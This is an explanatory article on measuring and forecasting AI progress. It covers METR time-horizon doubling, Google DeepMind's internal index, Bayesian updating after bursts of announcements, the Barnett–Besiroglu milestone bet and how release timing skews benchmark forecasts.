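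These tests can't yet settle what happened in autumn 2026. The April test started every curve with at least four or five data points, but the index's record has moved only twice since June. At one record every seven weeks, a comparable test of the new period will need about six more months. A gradual acceleration would be even harder to date because a test with one bend assumes a sudden change, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

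In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. Those two figures alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, or every 4.4 months if the latest model had come out a month later, so a one-month delay makes little difference over a period that long.

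A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* had already estimated that rate from METR's previous update, up from about threefold a year before 2024. METR's November figure is therefore good evidence that progress is faster than it was in 2023, but not that it sped up again during 2026. At 5 index points per doubling, the rate equals about 17 points a year, close to the rates over the long windows in the table and far below 27. The conversion is rough, because Epoch AI estimated it when the index began.

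The time horizon is hard to measure for the most capable models. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, they can't be used to find the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. METR has added longer tasks and removed faulty ones, and after one revision the estimated pace of progress rose considerably. Part of a change in the estimated doubling time can therefore come from changes to the tasks.

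Longer tasks are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### Google DeepMind's account of its own pace

A company can measure its own progress without waiting for a release, which removes most of the timing problem. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Scores on its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

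Gemini 4 Argon was an exception, scoring above the company's trend. Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and more investment by the organisation, not to AI speeding up the research. That explanation fits FutureSearch's report that Google had given Gemini 4 its largest computing budget ever, but outsiders can't check it without knowing the internal scores and how much computing power each model used.

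A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, gave a different emphasis in an interview, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements could both be true if that help only kept progress steady as the work became harder, or if it has become important since October.

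Google DeepMind's steady index is evidence about only one company, which is not in the lead. Argon entered the Artificial Analysis index, a rival to Epoch AI's, in ninth place, and GPT-6 Astra kept the Epoch record until Fable 5.2 came out. A model can therefore score well above its maker's trend without raising the public record. Extra computing power also raises a model's score without necessarily changing the company's rate of improvement. If extra computing power explains Argon's score, Google's later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, unless the company keeps increasing its computing budget faster than before.

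## How much to change a forecast after a burst

Showing whether progress has changed speed takes months of new records on a capability index, but people who see a burst want to know right away how much to change their minds. They can work this out with Bayes' rule by multiplying each explanation's prior probability (how likely it seemed beforehand) by the chance of the observed event under that explanation, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

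### Five announcements in a week

Suppose that one notable announcement a week is normal and that five arrive in one week. There are three explanations to compare:

- Progress is steady. The average is still one a week, and this week was luck.
- Announcements are bunching. A deadline or event has raised the average to two for this week only.
- The pace has really doubled. The average is now two a week and will stay there.

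If announcements arrive independently, the chance of exactly five in a week is 0.0031 when the weekly average is one and 0.0361 when it is two, according to the formula used in the scan test.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of five | Prior × chance | Probability after the burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 65% | 0.0031 | 0.0020 | 14% |
| Bunching | 30% | 0.0361 | 0.0108 | 74% |
| Real doubling | 5% | 0.0361 | 0.0018 | 12% |

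The burst is strong evidence against an ordinary week, but most of the probability moves to bunching. Bunching was six times as likely as a doubling before the burst, and it still is, because both give the same chance of seeing five announcements. Even ten announcements that week couldn't have raised the probability of a doubling above one in seven.

Now suppose that the next eight weeks bring eight announcements. Under steady progress or bunching, eight is the average for that period, and the chance of exactly eight is 0.140. Under a doubling the average is 16, and the chance of eight is only 0.012. The doubling's probability becomes

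*0.123 × 0.012 / (0.123 × 0.012 + 0.877 × 0.140) = 0.012*

or about 1%. If 16 announcements had arrived instead, it would have risen to 76%. The weeks after a burst are better evidence than the burst because only then do bunching and a doubling lead to different counts.

The priors in this example are invented, so it is worth trying others.

| Priors: steady, bunching, doubling | Doubling after the burst | After 8 more in eight weeks | After 16 more in eight weeks |
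|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, 30%, 5% | 12% | 1% | 76% |
| 95%, 0%, 5% | 38% | 5% | 93% |
| 85%, 10%, 5% | 23% | 2% | 86% |
| 35%, 60%, 5% | 7% | 1% | 64% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 37% | 5% | 93% |

The observers in the first four rows agree beforehand on how likely the doubling is and disagree only about bunching. That disagreement alone makes their estimates of its probability range from 7% to 38% after the burst. Two months later they mostly agree again, whether the count has been high or low.

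Five percent is a high prior for a doubling that starts in one particular week. A 5% chance that one starts at some point in the year works out to about 0.1% for any single week, and the burst raises that only to about 0.3%. The doubling could also have started earlier in the year, but the quiet weeks before the burst are evidence against that.

The example also assumes five separate events. An alarmed April 2022 post by Not Relevant cited four works, three of them from Google. Four independent announcements in a week are 5.9 times as likely with a weekly average of two as with an average of one. Counting Google's three as a single event leaves two events and lowers the ratio to 1.5, which is very weak evidence for the higher average.

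### When one result is enough

A count treats every announcement alike, so it misses how much evidence a single result can provide. Suppose an observer thinks a result has a 10% chance of appearing this year if progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow. Seeing the result multiplies the odds of fast progress by ten. If the observer gave fast progress a 5% chance beforehand, that rises to about 34%, whether the result came out alone or in a crowded week.

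OpenAI's o3 produced a result of this kind. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast AI scores for the end of 2025, including on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened on 30 November 2024. Before it closed on 20 January 2025, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%, already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025.

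People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts than those who answered before it. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the later group's median was about 10% too high. The median of all the answers was 40%, close to the final score of 40.7%, but it combined early forecasts that were far too low with later ones that were somewhat too high.

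The forecasters were right to change their forecasts a lot after one announcement, but they changed them slightly too much. The article's author made the same mistake in May 2025 by expecting the score to clearly pass 50% by December. A jump from 2% to 24% shows that the old trend was wrong, but it is much weaker evidence that the next jump will be as large.

### The bet against the alarm

Barnett and Besiroglu thought that Not Relevant's post strongly overstated the danger. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached by a set deadline. Anyone who disagreed could choose a deadline of 1 January 2026 at even odds, or 1 January 2030 at odds of three to one in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour.

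Barnett later went back over the list and was shocked by how badly he had judged most of it.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | The trend pointed to 90% within a few years, and guessing alone gives 25% |
| A training run of 10³⁰ operations, or one using $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Easily reached if training runs kept doubling in size every six months |
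| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need no sophisticated insight |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass the test |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | Still a sound prediction |
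| A Tesla that drives 100,000 miles with less than one major mistake | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime, so the bar was lower than he had thought |

Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version.

These odds were a poor match for the forecasts in dispute, as several commenters complained. Helm-Burger's side of the bet made sense only for someone at least 75% sure that two milestones would be reached by 2030, while Not Relevant had claimed only a 30% chance of danger. Barnett answered that the milestones were far easier than human-level AI, so anyone who thought danger had a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. He also said that he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but it was still worth taking because he needed only a 25% chance of winning.

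On 30 June 2022, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced Minerva, a Google model that scored 50.3% on MATH. The best published score until then was 6.9%. This was the first serious setback for Barnett, who lowered his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

Barnett moved his forecast for human-level AI by only a few years. He had downloaded the problems and found many of them simple. He also noticed that the old record belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and that nobody had fine-tuned anything larger for the test. Much of the jump therefore came from a low starting point. Another commenter argued that if existing models had been capable of this all along, Barnett had been underestimating them and should change his forecast more.

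By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose the bet, and in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) he wrote that his views had changed substantially. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and both paid.

Neither was conceding that two milestones had definitely been met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for instance, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He conceded nearly three years early because he thought he would lose and didn't want to hear people declare victory for years.

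### Who was right?

Three years after the alarmed post, one reader wrote that it had been right and its critics wrong. The case for this is fairly good. The people who bet against the post lost early. Its window of three to seven years runs from April 2025 to April 2029, and during that window OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra might be capable of cyberattacks. Such an ability is at least close to what Not Relevant was worried about.

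Barnett replied that the bet was about benchmarks and spending, not danger. When an AI system masters one benchmark, researchers usually invent a harder one, and he saw a huge gap between high scores and a transformed economy. After conceding, he said that over two years his median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His date for AI that radically changes the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047, which is still far outside Not Relevant's window.

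Later evidence supports his claim about the gap. Another reader checked the list in 2025 and found that AI had met the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but not the dishwasher and Tesla ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra scored ten predictions she had made that January. Several AI systems had earned perfect marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, but she couldn't tell whether any could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and she was sure none could organise a wedding.

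Across all ten, Cotra found that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't think she had to raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes by the same amount, because she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

But Barnett can't treat the lost bet as irrelevant to danger. He chose the milestones because he thought they would be very easy for any system a few steps from human level. If missing them would have been evidence against dangerous AI arriving soon, then reaching them has to be evidence for it. Suppose two milestones had a 95% chance of both being reached in time if dangerous AI was near, and a 50% chance otherwise. Reaching them would then raise the 30% estimate in Not Relevant to 45%, and a sceptic's 5% to 9%. That is a real change, but it wouldn't settle their disagreement.

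Most of the errors Barnett found were in how he had judged the tests and the trends, and he could have found them before the burst in April 2022. So the outcome doesn't show that the busy week was good evidence of faster progress. Someone who discounts a burst returns to their forecast from the week before, which may already have underestimated the pace of progress.

Bunching is also no evidence about the content of the papers. PaLM was part of the burst, and Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva came out only 87 days after PaLM and was the first model to put the bet in doubt. An observer who dismissed PaLM because announcements bunch in the spring would have overlooked the model Minerva was built on.

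Forecasters on the site Metaculus did react that April. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) reports that their predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), as the site defines it, moved six years earlier, to 2036. A commenter pointed out that the same forecast had stood at 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 in October 2021. Because the forecast had already moved by 15 years in 14 months, the six-year change is hard to interpret.

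### Forecasts that depend on one release date

Minerva also far exceeded the prediction in a forecasting contest. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best published scores on several benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted 12.7% on MATH for 2022. Google announced Minerva's 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Steinhardt was told that the timing was a coincidence.

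The forecast was therefore about 38 points too low. But if Google had waited one more day, the best published score would still have been 6.9%. The same forecast would then have been about 6 points too high, and people would have concluded that the forecasters expected too much of AI.

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) published the Minerva paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, at NeurIPS, whose deadline for full papers was 19 May. They probably had most of the result six weeks before the public saw it, though they may have improved the scores in the meantime.

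The Minerva paper also came out around when first answers were due in a second forecasting contest. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) examines this tournament, which compared AI experts with "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters' first answers on MATH, due around July 2022, gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. The experts' first answers were much higher. The experts may have understood the field better, or they may have heard about Minerva before answering.

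For some questions, a few people already know the answer. One participant in both contests stayed out of the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before its release. He said that using it would betray whoever had entrusted him with it. Hypermind's forecasts for June 2023 closed on 14 August 2022, the same month OpenAI finished training GPT-4, whose score settled the MMLU question.

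A forecaster answering a question like this should separate what AI systems will be able to do from what companies will have published. Suppose the forecaster gives a 60% chance that some laboratory will have a model that scores above a benchmark threshold by the closing date. If laboratories usually take two months to release a result, only models finished at least two months before that date count, which might lower the chance to 45%. If there is an 80% chance that the laboratory then reports its score on the benchmark, the forecast is 0.45 × 0.80, or 36%.

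Steinhardt did something similar for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). He counted six leading language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year, which gives an 18% chance of a year with none. For mathematics papers he guessed 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were independent, there would be a 6% chance of a year with neither. He raised this to 12% because a year with few papers of one kind would probably have few of the other, and because a new language model might not be tested on the MATH benchmark. His forecast therefore included a 12% chance of no significant progress, however fast he thought AI was improving.

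He also looked for progress that nobody had published yet. The record on MMLU was 67.5%, held by Chinchilla, but Minerva was about 20 points better on the 19 science and mathematics subjects out of 57. A model that combined their strengths would score

*67.5 + (75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%*

Steinhardt said MMLU was in this sense "already" at 74.2%, though no paper had reported such a score. Hypermind's median forecast for the following June was lower, at 72.5%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. Steinhardt did better than Hypermind on MMLU. The actual scores fell at the 66th percentile of his MMLU forecast and the 41st percentile of his MATH forecast.

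The MATH record in 2023 was 69.6%, from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which appeared on 31 May. A question that closed on 30 May would probably have resolved about 18 points lower. In both years, then, moving one release by a month or less would have changed the result a lot.

Forecasters can also adjust too much for unreported results. Many respondents to AI Digest's survey expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, because high scores would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was 62% and the final score was 82%.

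People who write forecasting questions can avoid much of this trouble by asking when AI will first reach a given score, instead of what the best score will be on a given day. A one-day change in the release date then changes the answer by one day. If a question has to use fixed dates, several dates a few months apart are safer than one.

The question should also say whether it is about when a system exists or when it is announced. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, pointed out that the site's questions ask when such systems will be publicly known, so their developers could have them earlier. Anyone using the forecast to plan for AGI's arrival has to subtract the expected release lag from the forecast date.

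A model released before a forecast's deadline may not be tested until after it. AI Digest's question about RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, closed at the end of 2025 with a score of 1.13 from Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had already been released and might have scored higher, but nobody had tested them. Counting every model released by the deadline, and giving evaluators three more months to test them, would fix this.

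Anyone who judges forecasters by such a question should work out what the answer would have been a month earlier and a month later. For MATH in 2022, those answers are 6.9% and at least 50.3%. A forecast of 12.7% is close to the first figure but far below the second, so ranking forecasters on that question alone would be a mistake.
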